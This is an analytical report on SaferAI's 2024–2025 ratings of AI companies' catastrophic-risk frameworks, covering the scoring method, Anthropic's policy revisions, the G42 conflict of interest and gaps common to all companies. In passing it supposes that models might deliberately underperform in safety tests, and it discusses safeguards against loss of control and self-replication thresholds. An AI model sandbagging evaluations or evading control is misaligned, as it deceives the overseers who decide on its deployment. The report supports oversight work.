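# SaferAI's July 2025 ratings of frontier AI companies' risk management

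## Safety frameworks, SaferAI and the first ratings of October 2024

On 17 July 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI published its second ratings of how AI companies manage catastrophic risk. It scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came first with 35%, and TIME reported that no company scored better than "weak".

### Safety frameworks and the law

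SaferAI rated companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its AI models. Anthropic (2023) used "catastrophic" to mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

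The frameworks' contents overlap a good deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's paper on the ratings, describes a typical framework as covering how the company looks for risks, which capabilities it regards as dangerous, what safeguards it will then apply, when it would pause and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, traces the idea to METR's own 2023 proposal. Anthropic put the first such policy into effect in September 2023.

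At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks. Twelve have done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Stelling and colleagues list six that made the promise but have not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the commitment. The July 2025 ratings cover only the twelve companies that published, so even the lowest-rated company had published a framework when several of its competitors had not.

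The Seoul promise was voluntary, but two jurisdictions have since written laws that refer to the frameworks. The EU AI Act puts legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models used only internally. A developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This rule probably gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, since "we may consider pausing" is much harder to violate than "we will pause".

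### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

SaferAI derives its criteria from a risk management scheme that its founder and colleagues published in 2025. The scheme borrows from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Four of its terms recur throughout the ratings, and an invented example shows how they fit together.

Suppose a company worries that its next model could help amateurs make a biological weapon. It starts by setting a *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk it will accept, ideally stated as a severity and a probability. For example, it might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model enables an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

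The company then does *risk modelling*, which means working out step by step how the capability could lead to the harm. Its experts estimate that ten groups a year would attempt such an attack and that practically all currently fail in the laboratory. If the groups had a model that solves laboratory problems as well as a trained virologist, the experts think one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. Ten attempts a year would then give a yearly risk of about 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the tolerance. The safeguards therefore have to keep 99 out of 100 groups from getting the model's help.

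The company then needs a *key risk indicator* (KRI), a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is. In this case it is the model's score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If virologists average 60% on the test, the company might set the threshold at 50% to leave a margin for error. The company also needs a *key control indicator* (KCI), a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, which here could be the share of hired attackers who fail to get dangerous help past the company's filters. The two indicators form an if-then rule: once a model scores 50% on the test, at least 99% of the attackers must fail. If only 90% fail, the remaining risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year, still ten times too high, and the company holds the model back until it has better filters.

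Real estimates would be far less reliable than these. SaferAI argues for making them anyway because a company that sets a capability threshold has already accepted some level of risk, whether or not it writes the number down. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post explaining SaferAI's first ratings, illustrates this with a conversation that the organization's staff kept encountering. One person thinks a set of safeguards is too weak because an attack with more than a million deaths is quite likely under them. The other puts the chance at 5% and finds that acceptable, since inaction seems at least as risky. They turn out to disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which no capability test can settle.

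SaferAI concedes in the same post that there is little public research on how to estimate probabilities from capabilities. In response, it points to nuclear power, where the early estimates were also poor. Producing them pushed experts to publish their methods, outsiders criticised the methods, and the estimates improved.

### SaferAI and Campos's critique of scaling policies

SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, is also a technical expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, bodies that write international and European standards. The organisation advises governments, AI safety institutes and companies. It co-wrote G42's framework, according to Campos's talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025). SaferAI then rated that framework in July 2025, and its paper discloses the conflict of interest. Most of SaferAI's money comes from the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to *Some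 Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024).

The complaint behind the ratings dates back to at least 2023. Soon after Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy that year, Campos compared such policies with ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, and concluded that they fell well short of it.

Campos's main objection was that the policies contained no risk tolerance with a likelihood attached. They started with capabilities, which he regarded as symptoms of a risk rather than the risk itself. For example, a policy might say that a model must not enable most people with a life sciences degree to build a bioweapon. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can tell whether enabling one in ten of them would be acceptable. Campos contrasted this with American nuclear regulation, which requires reactor designs to keep the theoretical frequency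 of core damage to 1 in 10,000 years.

He also criticized the lack of a systematic search for unforeseen risks. Nuclear accidents tend to surprise plant operators, and he expected the same of AI accidents. He attacked clauses that let a company relax its limits when a less careful competitor pulls ahead. Every company believes it is one of the careful ones, so he thought such a clause undid the commitment. As a check, he suggested that an independent body pick a panel of forecasters and risk experts to estimate how likely a catastrophe is under the safeguards the policies prescribe.

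The nuclear comparison is imperfect because engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large language model. Campos knew this and took it as a reason to demand more of AI companies. Anthropic instead responded to this lack of understanding by defining its safeguards in stages. Its policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a series of increasingly strict safeguards modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The higher levels concern systems that nobody has built, and Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore defined ASL-2, for its models at the time, and ASL-3, for the next level of danger, and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

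### The first round

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024. The governor of California had just vetoed a bill to regulate the AI industry, and Campos told Chow that the ratings would fill a gap while governments made no such assessments themselves. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio endorsed the ratings, saying, "We can't let them grade their own homework."

The first round rated six companies from 0 (little or no risk management) to 5, with anything above 4 counting as strong. SaferAI scored them on three dimensions, which were risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. It left out governance (who makes decisions and who checks them) because good governance should already improve the other scores, so rating it separately might count it twice. SaferAI considered everything the companies had made public, including research papers and system cards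 (the reports that accompany new models). It also assessed the companies' red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws) but did none of its own.

Chow gives exact scores only for the highest and lowest scorers, Anthropic at 2.2 and xAI at 0, and labels for the rest. TIME later reported Meta's first-round score as 14%, or 0.7 out of 5. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta, which would be roughly 1.4. According to TIME, DeepMind ranked second, so OpenAI scored somewhere between DeepMind and Meta.

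| Company | Label | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | moderate | 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | weak | about 1.4 |
| OpenAI | weak | between 0.7 and about 1.4 |
| Meta | very weak | 0.7 |
| Mistral AI | very weak | above 0, below OpenAI |
| xAI | very weak | 0 |

xAI's zero reflects a lack of published information more than known bad practice. Campos explained that the company had published almost nothing about risk management, and he hoped it would publish more within six months. The other five had published more but shared a weakness in risk tolerance, the area where companies fell furthest short. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* notes that none of them had stated a quantitative tolerance. Anthropic, for instance, had promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels" without specifying those levels.

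### The downgrade of Anthropic

Anthropic kept its score of 2.2 for only a few weeks. On 15 October 2024 it adopted version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and later that month SaferAI cut the score to 1.9. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that the new policy had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with descriptions, so outsiders had to trust the company on things they could previously have checked. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology advanced.

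His example was the ASL-3 threshold for autonomy. In version 1.0, a model reached this threshold when it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help, which Anthropic defined as a "50% aggregate success rate" on tasks listed in an appendix. This is close to a KRI with a threshold, since the model's success rate on the tasks can be measured and compared with 50%.

Version 2.0 replaces it with a threshold for autonomous AI research, the text of which is reproduced in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum. A model can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", as judged by performance on "representative tasks". The definition doesn't list those tasks or set a pass mark, so Anthropic has to supply both before the threshold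 can trigger anything.

The other way is to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, for which Anthropic does give a number. It estimated that the computing power behind frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a factor of 3. Together, these multiply "effective" computing power by about 35 a year. A model crosses the line if two years of such progress happen in one, which means growth by a factor of 35², or roughly 1,000. As the commentary points out, effective computing power has to be inferred from noisy benchmark results, and a company that waits until it has observed a year of thousandfold growth will by then be progressing even faster.

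The new threshold is also much higher. Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself but could not replace a junior researcher would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, its autonomy alone no longer triggers them. Anthropic added a lower checkpoint, the ability to do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By the time a model reaches it, Anthropic "aim[s]" to have met the ASL-3 security standard or to be close to it, but does not commit to this.

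SaferAI's objection overstates how firm the old number was. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the original evaluations as placeholders and reports that the company had already used a different set, which it considered more accurate. A 50% pass mark constrains a company less than it appears to if the company can change the evaluations, though publishing them at least lets outsiders notice the change.

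Version 2.0 also has more objectives and fewer specific measures for safeguards. The commentary describes the new approach to releasing ASL-3 models as closer to a promise to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Its author found this reasonable, because it is hard to know years ahead which measures will work. But much then depends on who judges the argument, and under version 2.0 that is essentially Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, with no strong outside audit.

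Anthropic justified the rewrite with the lessons of its first year. A review had found that the company completed one set of evaluations three days late, was unclear about how to record changes to the placeholder tests, and ran some tests without standard techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most, but concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. It also doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had made teams put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. Anthropic also wanted a policy that other companies could adopt, one that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes as "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

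These are decent reasons for loosening the timetable and for not tying a policy to a fixed list of tests. They explain much less well why Anthropic raised the threshold for autonomy, or why it widened the kind of escape clause that Campos had criticised in 2023. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards imminent catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Under version 2.0, Anthropic may lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangers the world. If it does so, it promises to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own contribution, and to press the US government for regulation.

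## How the July 2025 ratings turn a document into a score

SaferAI marked Anthropic down in October 2024 because the wording of its policy had become vaguer. In the second round, SaferAI scored companies only on the wording of their policies.

### SaferAI's benchmark

SaferAI based its criteria on the framework that Campos, Papadatos and four colleagues set out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). Each of the framework's four parts became a dimension of the ratings.

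Under risk identification, a company lists known dangers from the literature, searches for unknown ones and models the risks. The search relies mainly on open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without a list of dangers to look for. Risk analysis and evaluation covers the company's risk tolerance and the paired thresholds for KRIs and KCIs.

Risk treatment covers the safeguards. Containment measures keep outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Deployment measures, such as filters and usage monitoring, limit misuse. Assurance processes are meant to show that a model capable of causing harm won't do so, for instance with techniques that detect deception inside the model. The company also has to keep measuring whether these safeguards work. Risk governance determines who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who checks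 them.

Stelling and colleagues point out that banks, airlines and nuclear operators already have risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors, and that AI companies can take most containment measures from ordinary cybersecurity. Risk analysis is harder to borrow, and they concede that mature methods for it may not exist yet. A company could therefore get a high mark on some criteria by adopting existing practices, but would have to develop new ones for others.

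Stelling and colleagues acknowledge another limit to the comparison with aviation and nuclear power. Those industries became safer largely by learning from accidents, and the hazards of a reactor stay roughly the same from year to year. But an AI catastrophe might be irreversible, and models keep gaining capabilities, possibly including the ability to deliberately underperform in safety tests. They conclude that AI companies need to plan further ahead than the older industries did.

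### Criteria, weights and marks

The *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies from A to F, includes SaferAI's marks for five companies. The Index's reviewers received these marks on 24 June 2025, about three weeks before SaferAI published its ratings. The sheets also show how the criteria are grouped within the four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total.

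| Dimension | Parts, with their weights inside the dimension | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | known risks 40%, unknown risks 20%, risk modelling 40% | 12 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | setting a risk tolerance 35%, turning it into indicators 65% | 15 |
| Risk treatment | safeguards 50%, continuous monitoring 50% | 19 |
| Risk governance | decision-making 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% | 20 |

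The sheets have 66 criteria, one more than SaferAI later published. The criteria are nested, so each one's share of the total score is the product of the weights at every level above it and its own. These shares differ a lot. The two largest, at 5% each, are for covering the known risks and for justifying any exclusions. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for 3.25%. A risk tolerance with both a severity and a probability, which Campos has wanted since 2023, counts for about 2.3%, and an executive risk officer for 0.85%.

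SaferAI set these weights by its own judgment of each practice's importance. They give more credit for explaining why a risk is out of scope than for promising to stop, and it is not obvious that they should. Someone who cared mostly about firm limits would weight the criteria differently, which would change how some companies rank.

For each criterion, SaferAI has a checklist of what a framework needs for a high mark. The scorer chooses from seven marks: 0% for no mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for an adequate one with important gaps, 75% for a thorough one, 90% for an excellent one and 100% for the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI thinks the difference between nothing and very little deserves precision, while judgements in the middle are coarser anyway. Semafor described 100% as exemplary implementation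 of safety measures, and SaferAI's own definitions also mention implementation, but the scorers see only what a company has written.

One criterion is whether a company describes its risk tolerance at least in words. Meta gets 75% because it names the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each risk area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI gets 50% because it gives a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but doesn't state a risk tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it and gets 10%.

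SaferAI gives lower marks for discretionary language. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework said that the company's safety case "will be updated" through red teaming and new threat models. Version 3.0, from September 2025, said it "may be updated if deemed necessary", and SaferAI lowered the mark for monitoring safeguards. This gives companies a reason to make firm promises, though SB 53 probably discourages this.

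SaferAI mostly takes weighted averages, but a company can sometimes earn the same credit in two ways. For deployment measures, it can describe them precisely and show that they suffice, or it can have third parties verify them. In the June marks, xAI scored 25% for its description (weighted 60%) and 50% for its proof (weighted 40%), which averages to 35%. SaferAI instead used xAI's higher mark of 50% for third-party verification, which brought it level with OpenAI on deployment measures. In August 2025, xAI published a new framework that dropped its commitment to external testing of its safeguards, so SaferAI cut the third-party mark.

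Finally, each total gets a label, the lowest of which is "very weak". The first-round scores and labels fit bands one point wide. As percentages, the same bands would put "weak" between 20% and 40% and "moderate" between 40% and 60%. That would fit the second round, in which Anthropic scored 35% and was rated no higher than "weak".

### What changed since the first round

SaferAI replaced its scale of 0 to 5 with percentages and made its criteria much more detailed. It also added governance, which it had left out in 2024 to avoid counting the same practice twice.

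That fear was reasonable. When xAI dropped its commitment to external red teaming, it lost marks under risk treatment for third-party verification and third-party replication of tests, and again under governance for external auditors. Governance also puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI for first place in the June marks. OpenAI averages 32% across the other three dimensions and Anthropic 31%, but Anthropic has 48% for governance and OpenAI has 38%.

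The biggest change is that SaferAI now reads only the safety framework instead of everything a company has published. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons:

- Large companies publish more, so counting everything would favour them.
- A framework is a standing commitment, while a paper or system card records what a company did once. SaferAI didn't know, for example, whether to credit a company for open-ended red teaming in 2022 if its current framework doesn't mention the practice.
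- System cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company, which makes them hard to mark consistently.

These are good reasons if the aim is to compare commitments, but the narrower scope can produce odd results. SaferAI's benchmark cites OpenAI's GPT-4o system card as a foundation for structured searches for hazards. Yet in the paper, OpenAI gets 0% for identifying unknown risks because its current framework contains no commitment to look for them. An earlier version included that commitment and a dedicated workstream for it. The zero reflects that dropped commitment, but it doesn't show that OpenAI fails to look for unknown risks. SaferAI accepts that some companies would score higher if it counted their other publications.

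### Anthropic's and Meta's marks for risk identification

Risk identification is the easiest dimension to recompute by hand. The table combines the June 2025 marks from the Future of Life Institute's published sheet with Meta's marks from the March 2026 version of SaferAI's paper. Each weight is a share of the risk identification score, which makes up a quarter of a company's total.

| Criterion | Weight | Anthropic, June 2025 | Meta, June 2025 | Meta, March 2026 |
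|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers known risks | 20% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Justifies exclusions | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Searches for unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Publishes risk models for all its risk areas | 16% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Defines its modelling method precisely | 11.2% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Feeds red-teaming results into its models | 2.4% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Puts severe and probable risks first | 2.4% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
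| Has third parties validate its models | 8% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| **Risk identification** | **100%** | **28%** | **33%** | **23%** |

Take Anthropic first. For known risks it has 50% and 10%, which average to 30%. For unknown risks it has nothing.

Risk modelling takes two steps. The three criteria about method carry 70%, 15% and 15% of a sub-score, so Anthropic gets 0.7 × 50 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 25, or about 40%. SaferAI then combines this with the mark for publishing risk models (50%) and the mark for third-party validation (25%):

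0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 25 = 41%

The score for the whole dimension is then 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 41, or about 28%, which adds roughly 7 points to Anthropic's total.

Meta scored lower than Anthropic on known risks, at 12.5%, and equally badly on unknown ones. It still reached 33% because it scored 69% for risk modelling, which contributed 28 of the 33 points. Meta organises its framework around catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that would lead to them, which is close to what SaferAI means by a risk model.

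### How far the marks depend on the marker

One researcher marked risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment for all twelve companies, and another marked governance. Two others then checked that the marks were consistent and well reasoned, and the group revised them until little disagreement remained. Stelling and colleagues report hardly any substantial disagreement. This arrangement should keep the standard even across companies. But it doesn't measure how closely two people would agree if they marked the same framework independently, because the reviewers started from a colleague's marks and reasons.

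The fall in Meta's score from 33% to 23% provides a rough test. The drop has three possible explanations: Meta changed its framework, SaferAI changed the criteria, or SaferAI reconsidered its marks.

Meta's score in this dimension fell because SaferAI gave it lower marks, although the weights are the same and so is the wording of the criteria on which Meta lost most. The cut from 90% to 50% for publishing risk models alone takes 6.4 points off the dimension. Lower marks for method and third-party validation take off another 4.8, and a higher mark for justifying exclusions adds back 2. Meta did not update its framework during SaferAI's analysis, as only xAI and Google DeepMind did, but SaferAI may have tightened the checklists behind the criteria.

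Meta's lower mark for publishing risk models looks more defensible than the original 90%. In the March 2026 version, SaferAI says the only risk model in any framework is xAI's five-step account of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. If that is right, Meta should never have had 90% for publishing risk models in all its risk areas.

SaferAI also changed marks for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks, like Meta's, stayed the same between June and the paper. Seven criteria in this dimension are comparable across the two versions, leaving aside unknown risks, where SaferAI replaced five criteria with two. Of the three companies' 21 marks on those seven criteria, SaferAI lowered nine and raised six. OpenAI's mark for publishing risk models fell from 75% to 25%, but its mark for justifying exclusions rose from 10% to 50%, even though that criterion now requires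 exclusions to be "clearly" justified. Because the changes partly cancelled out, OpenAI's mark for the whole dimension only rose from 27% to 32%.

SaferAI did change the criteria for risk analysis. The sheet that the Future of Life Institute published scores companies on whether they define thresholds and tolerances for "most" risks, while the paper scores them on whether they do so for "all" risks. As a result, Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores for describing their KRI thresholds in words fell from 90% to 50%. A stricter standard is reasonable, but SaferAI says it will "keep our methodology fixed" so that it can track companies over time. Anyone comparing the two sets of scores could easily think the drop came from weaker frameworks rather than the new wording.

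The figures also contain some clear errors. In the June marks, OpenAI has 1% for speak-up culture, which isn't a value on the scale, but this affects its total by less than a tenth of a point. More importantly, the March 2026 version of the paper contains two sets of figures for risk analysis. The results section has OpenAI at 28% and Meta at 27%, while the appendix has OpenAI at 25% and Meta at 30%. With 28%, OpenAI's four dimensions average 34%, the same as Anthropic's.

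A total built from 65 marks is more stable than any single mark. Meta's loss of 9 points in risk identification lowers its total by only about 2 points. Averaging the June marks gives Meta 26%, while SaferAI published 22% on 17 July, so even a total can apparently change by 4 points within weeks. That is much less than the gap between Anthropic at 35% and Cohere at 8%, but more than the two points between Anthropic and OpenAI.

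SaferAI mainly answers worries about judgement by publishing its reasons. It explains each of the 780 marks (65 criteria for twelve companies) and suggests an improvement for each, so a company that feels unfairly treated can point to the sentence SaferAI missed. SaferAI contrasts this with expert panels, whose members often don't document how they reached a grade. Publishing reasons is a real advantage, and it lets outsiders find the inconsistencies above. But a written reason shows only that a mark is defensible, and on a scale with steps of 25 points, two neighbouring marks can both be defensible. Blind double-marking of two or three frameworks would show how often that happens.

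### The conflict of interest over G42

Judgement matters most for G42, the Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped write. G42 ranks third in the paper with 25%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI disclosed its role in writing the framework and put G42's marks through the same cross-review as every other company's, but the reviewers also worked for SaferAI.

The connection could have helped G42 in two ways. The scorers might have been lenient, which readers can check against the published reasons. Or G42 might have scored well because its advisers knew what SaferAI looks for. In that case, the comparison with other companies would be uneven even if every mark were correct.

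G42's marks partly fit the second possibility. It scores 90% each for describing the security that each capability level requires, for external audits, and for sharing information with governments and other companies. Its 42% for governance is more than twice the median of 20%, and without that dimension it would fall behind both Meta and Google DeepMind. In the other three dimensions it is within three points of the median. It scores just 7% for setting a risk tolerance, SaferAI's main demand, which evidently didn't make it into the document despite SaferAI's help.

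## The July 2025 scores and which companies moved

In July 2025 Anthropic came first again, OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place among the companies rated twice, and xAI rose above zero. TIME published the scores of five companies. The table compares them with the first-round scores, converted from points out of 5, and with the scores in the March 2026 version of SaferAI's paper.

| Company | First round, October 2024 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
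|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44%, cut to 38% the same month | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | about 25–28% | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | not rated | – | 24% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | about 28% | 20% | 20% |
| Microsoft | not rated | – | 18% |
| Amazon | not rated | – | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | not rated | – | 16% |
| Magic | not rated | – | 11% |
| Naver | not rated | – | 10% |
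| Cohere | not rated | – | 8% |
| Mistral AI | above 0%, below OpenAI | not rated | not rated |

OpenAI's first-round score is an estimate. The company ranked below Google DeepMind, which scored about 28%. TIME named xAI and Meta as the companies that improved most, so OpenAI gained less than Meta's 8 points and must have started above 25%.

A dash means that TIME gave no July score. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported only that risk management was "weak to very weak" at all twelve companies. Versions of SaferAI's paper differ slightly, and the 25% for G42 in the discussion of its conflict of interest comes from a version with a higher governance mark.

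Mistral dropped out because it had published no framework, and the Future of Life Institute still reported none in its Summer 2026 Index. This is a weakness of rating only companies with published frameworks, since a company without one is left out instead of ranked last. If SaferAI gave zeros to the six companies that promised a framework in Seoul but never published one, the median score in the March 2026 paper would fall from 18% to about 14%.

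### Why the scores moved

The rises of xAI and Meta are the easiest to explain, because both companies published their first frameworks in February 2025, between the two rounds. xAI's was only a draft, but it named risks, thresholds and people responsible. Meta's included threat scenarios, such as a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help.

OpenAI's rise is harder to explain. When it replaced its framework in April 2025, it dropped its commitment to look for unknown risks, which should have lowered its score. But the new framework describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and makes recommendations to management. SaferAI gives OpenAI 90% for this group, the highest mark any company received for an advisory committee.

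Anthropic's score fell by 9 points in total. SaferAI took off 6 in October 2024, when the company made its policy vaguer, and the other 3 by July 2025. In May, days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic removed a commitment to have protections against insider threats in place by the time it released models of that calibre. Campos told TIME that this was "very bad process." Anthropic did not immediately respond to the magazine.

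His complaint is mainly about timing. A commitment to have a safeguard ready before releasing a certain kind of model is useful only if it still holds when that release is near. But the change can't have lowered Anthropic's score much under the second round's weights. If SaferAI lowered the two most relevant marks (for defining security measures and for stating what security must achieve) by a full step of 25 points each, the total would fall by less than a point. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the new method.

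Google DeepMind dropped from second to fourth among the five companies. Campos said this was because it does good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies, and because it released its Gemini 2.5 model without sharing safety information, which he called an "egregious failure".

SaferAI now assesses only companies' frameworks, so only the lack of commitments can explain the score. A missing safety report should not affect it, and good research no longer raises it. That change lowers the score of a company like Google DeepMind, and some of its fall would have happened even if its conduct and policies had stayed the same.

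### Whether the two rounds can be compared

Of the five companies rated twice, three scored higher in the second round and two scored lower. The four companies other than xAI averaged about 28% in both rounds. *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, describes AI developers as "generally improving" their risk management, which these scores barely support.

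Even that comparison is flawed, because a percentage doesn't mean the same thing in both rounds. SaferAI told TIME that the more detailed method accounts for some of the differences. To separate changes in its method from changes at the companies, SaferAI would have to score the 2024 documents with the 2025 criteria. Its paper doesn't do this. It tracks revisions only at xAI and Google DeepMind, starting from the frameworks they had in early 2025.

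Among other changes in method, the second round added governance as a dimension. The effect of this addition can be estimated from SaferAI's June governance marks, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published. Anthropic had 48%, OpenAI 38%, xAI 23%, Google DeepMind 16% and Meta 15%. If these marks were unchanged in July, the scores without governance would have been about 31% for both Anthropic and OpenAI, 24% for Meta, 21% for Google DeepMind and 16% for xAI.

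The new governance dimension therefore made Anthropic's fall smaller. On the three dimensions that roughly match the first round's, its score fell by 13 points from the original 44%, or by 7 from the reduced 38%. For Google DeepMind, governance explains only about one point of an 8-point fall. The rest could be due to the narrower range of documents and the stricter criteria, or to a weaker framework, but the published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

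xAI's rise is the most solid of these changes, because a company with no framework would have scored zero under the second round's method too. The same reasoning suggests that Meta's 8-point gain understates its progress. Its original 14% came from other publications, and on frameworks alone it went from nothing to 22%. Anthropic's 6-point cut in October 2024 also rests on a fair comparison, since SaferAI marked the old and new policies within weeks of each other and on the same scale. OpenAI's 13-point lead over Google DeepMind in July is too large to put down to marking error. It shows that OpenAI had the better framework under the new criteria, but not that OpenAI improved while Google DeepMind got worse.

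### What nearly all the frameworks lacked

The companies' shared weaknesses matter more than most of these changes. The marks below come from the March 2026 version of the paper, which covers frameworks published up to September 2025.

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for looking for unknown risks before release, and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them describes a process for finding risks not already listed. Meta does better after release, with workshops where experts look for new threat scenarios and design tests for them. But it adds a new kind of risk to its framework only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so it might not add one for a model that made most of an attack much easier.

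Meta scored highest for setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. All three describe the outcomes they want to prevent, and OpenAI and xAI put numbers on the harm. None of the twelve companies says how likely a catastrophe can be before the risk becomes unacceptable, and all of them scored 0% for combining a severity with a probability.

This gap causes others. The company in the invented bioweapon example needed its risk tolerance to derive the target for its filters. It is therefore unsurprising that no company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

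The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. OpenAI scored highest at 30%, followed by Google DeepMind at 22% and Anthropic at 14%. OpenAI lists conditions that would make a misaligned model safe enough, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. These are goals, and OpenAI doesn't specify in its framework how it would measure whether a model meets them. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" that its models are safe, but gave no plan for doing so.

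Nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model won't work against its developers, so low marks for this are more excusable than low marks elsewhere. But all twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish about their models, a promise they could make immediately.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI calculates a peer ceiling by taking the highest mark any company got on each criterion and combining these marks with the usual weights. It uses this ceiling to separate what companies can't yet do from what they could do but haven't. The ceiling is 54%, three times the median of 18%. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, a repost from SaferAI's ratings site, gives an earlier ceiling of 53%, from when Anthropic led with 35%.

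| Dimension | Median, March 2026 | Peer ceiling, March 2026 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve a good deal by adopting each other's practices. G42 has a management risk committee, OpenAI and Naver have board committees that oversee risk decisions, and Anthropic has an executive responsible for its scaling policy, but no company has all three. In risk analysis, even combining the companies' best practices gives a score of only 39%, which fits SaferAI's view that the methods may not exist yet.

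Anthropic could raise its total from 34% to about 38% without new research by matching the best companies on three criteria: a management risk committee, a committee that advises management on risk, and a board committee that oversees risk decisions. It would have to give those committees real work, though, and a framework can't prove that they do any.

The ceiling may be somewhat too high. It uses the best of twelve marks on every criterion, which favors marks where the scorer was too generous over those where the scorer was too harsh. Because the scale has steps of 25 points, these errors could add up to a sizable difference. Some of the best marks also come from companies with less at stake. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. SaferAI acknowledges that companies with less capable models may find it easier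 to publish ambitious promises, since they are less likely to have to act on them soon.

G42's conflict of interest has a limited effect here. The company holds the top mark alone on only three criteria, and removing it would lower the ceiling by about 1.5 points. The main conclusion would also hold unless the ceiling were far too high. Most companies could improve their frameworks a lot by copying commitments that a competitor has already published, though they might not keep them.

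### Revisions after July 2025

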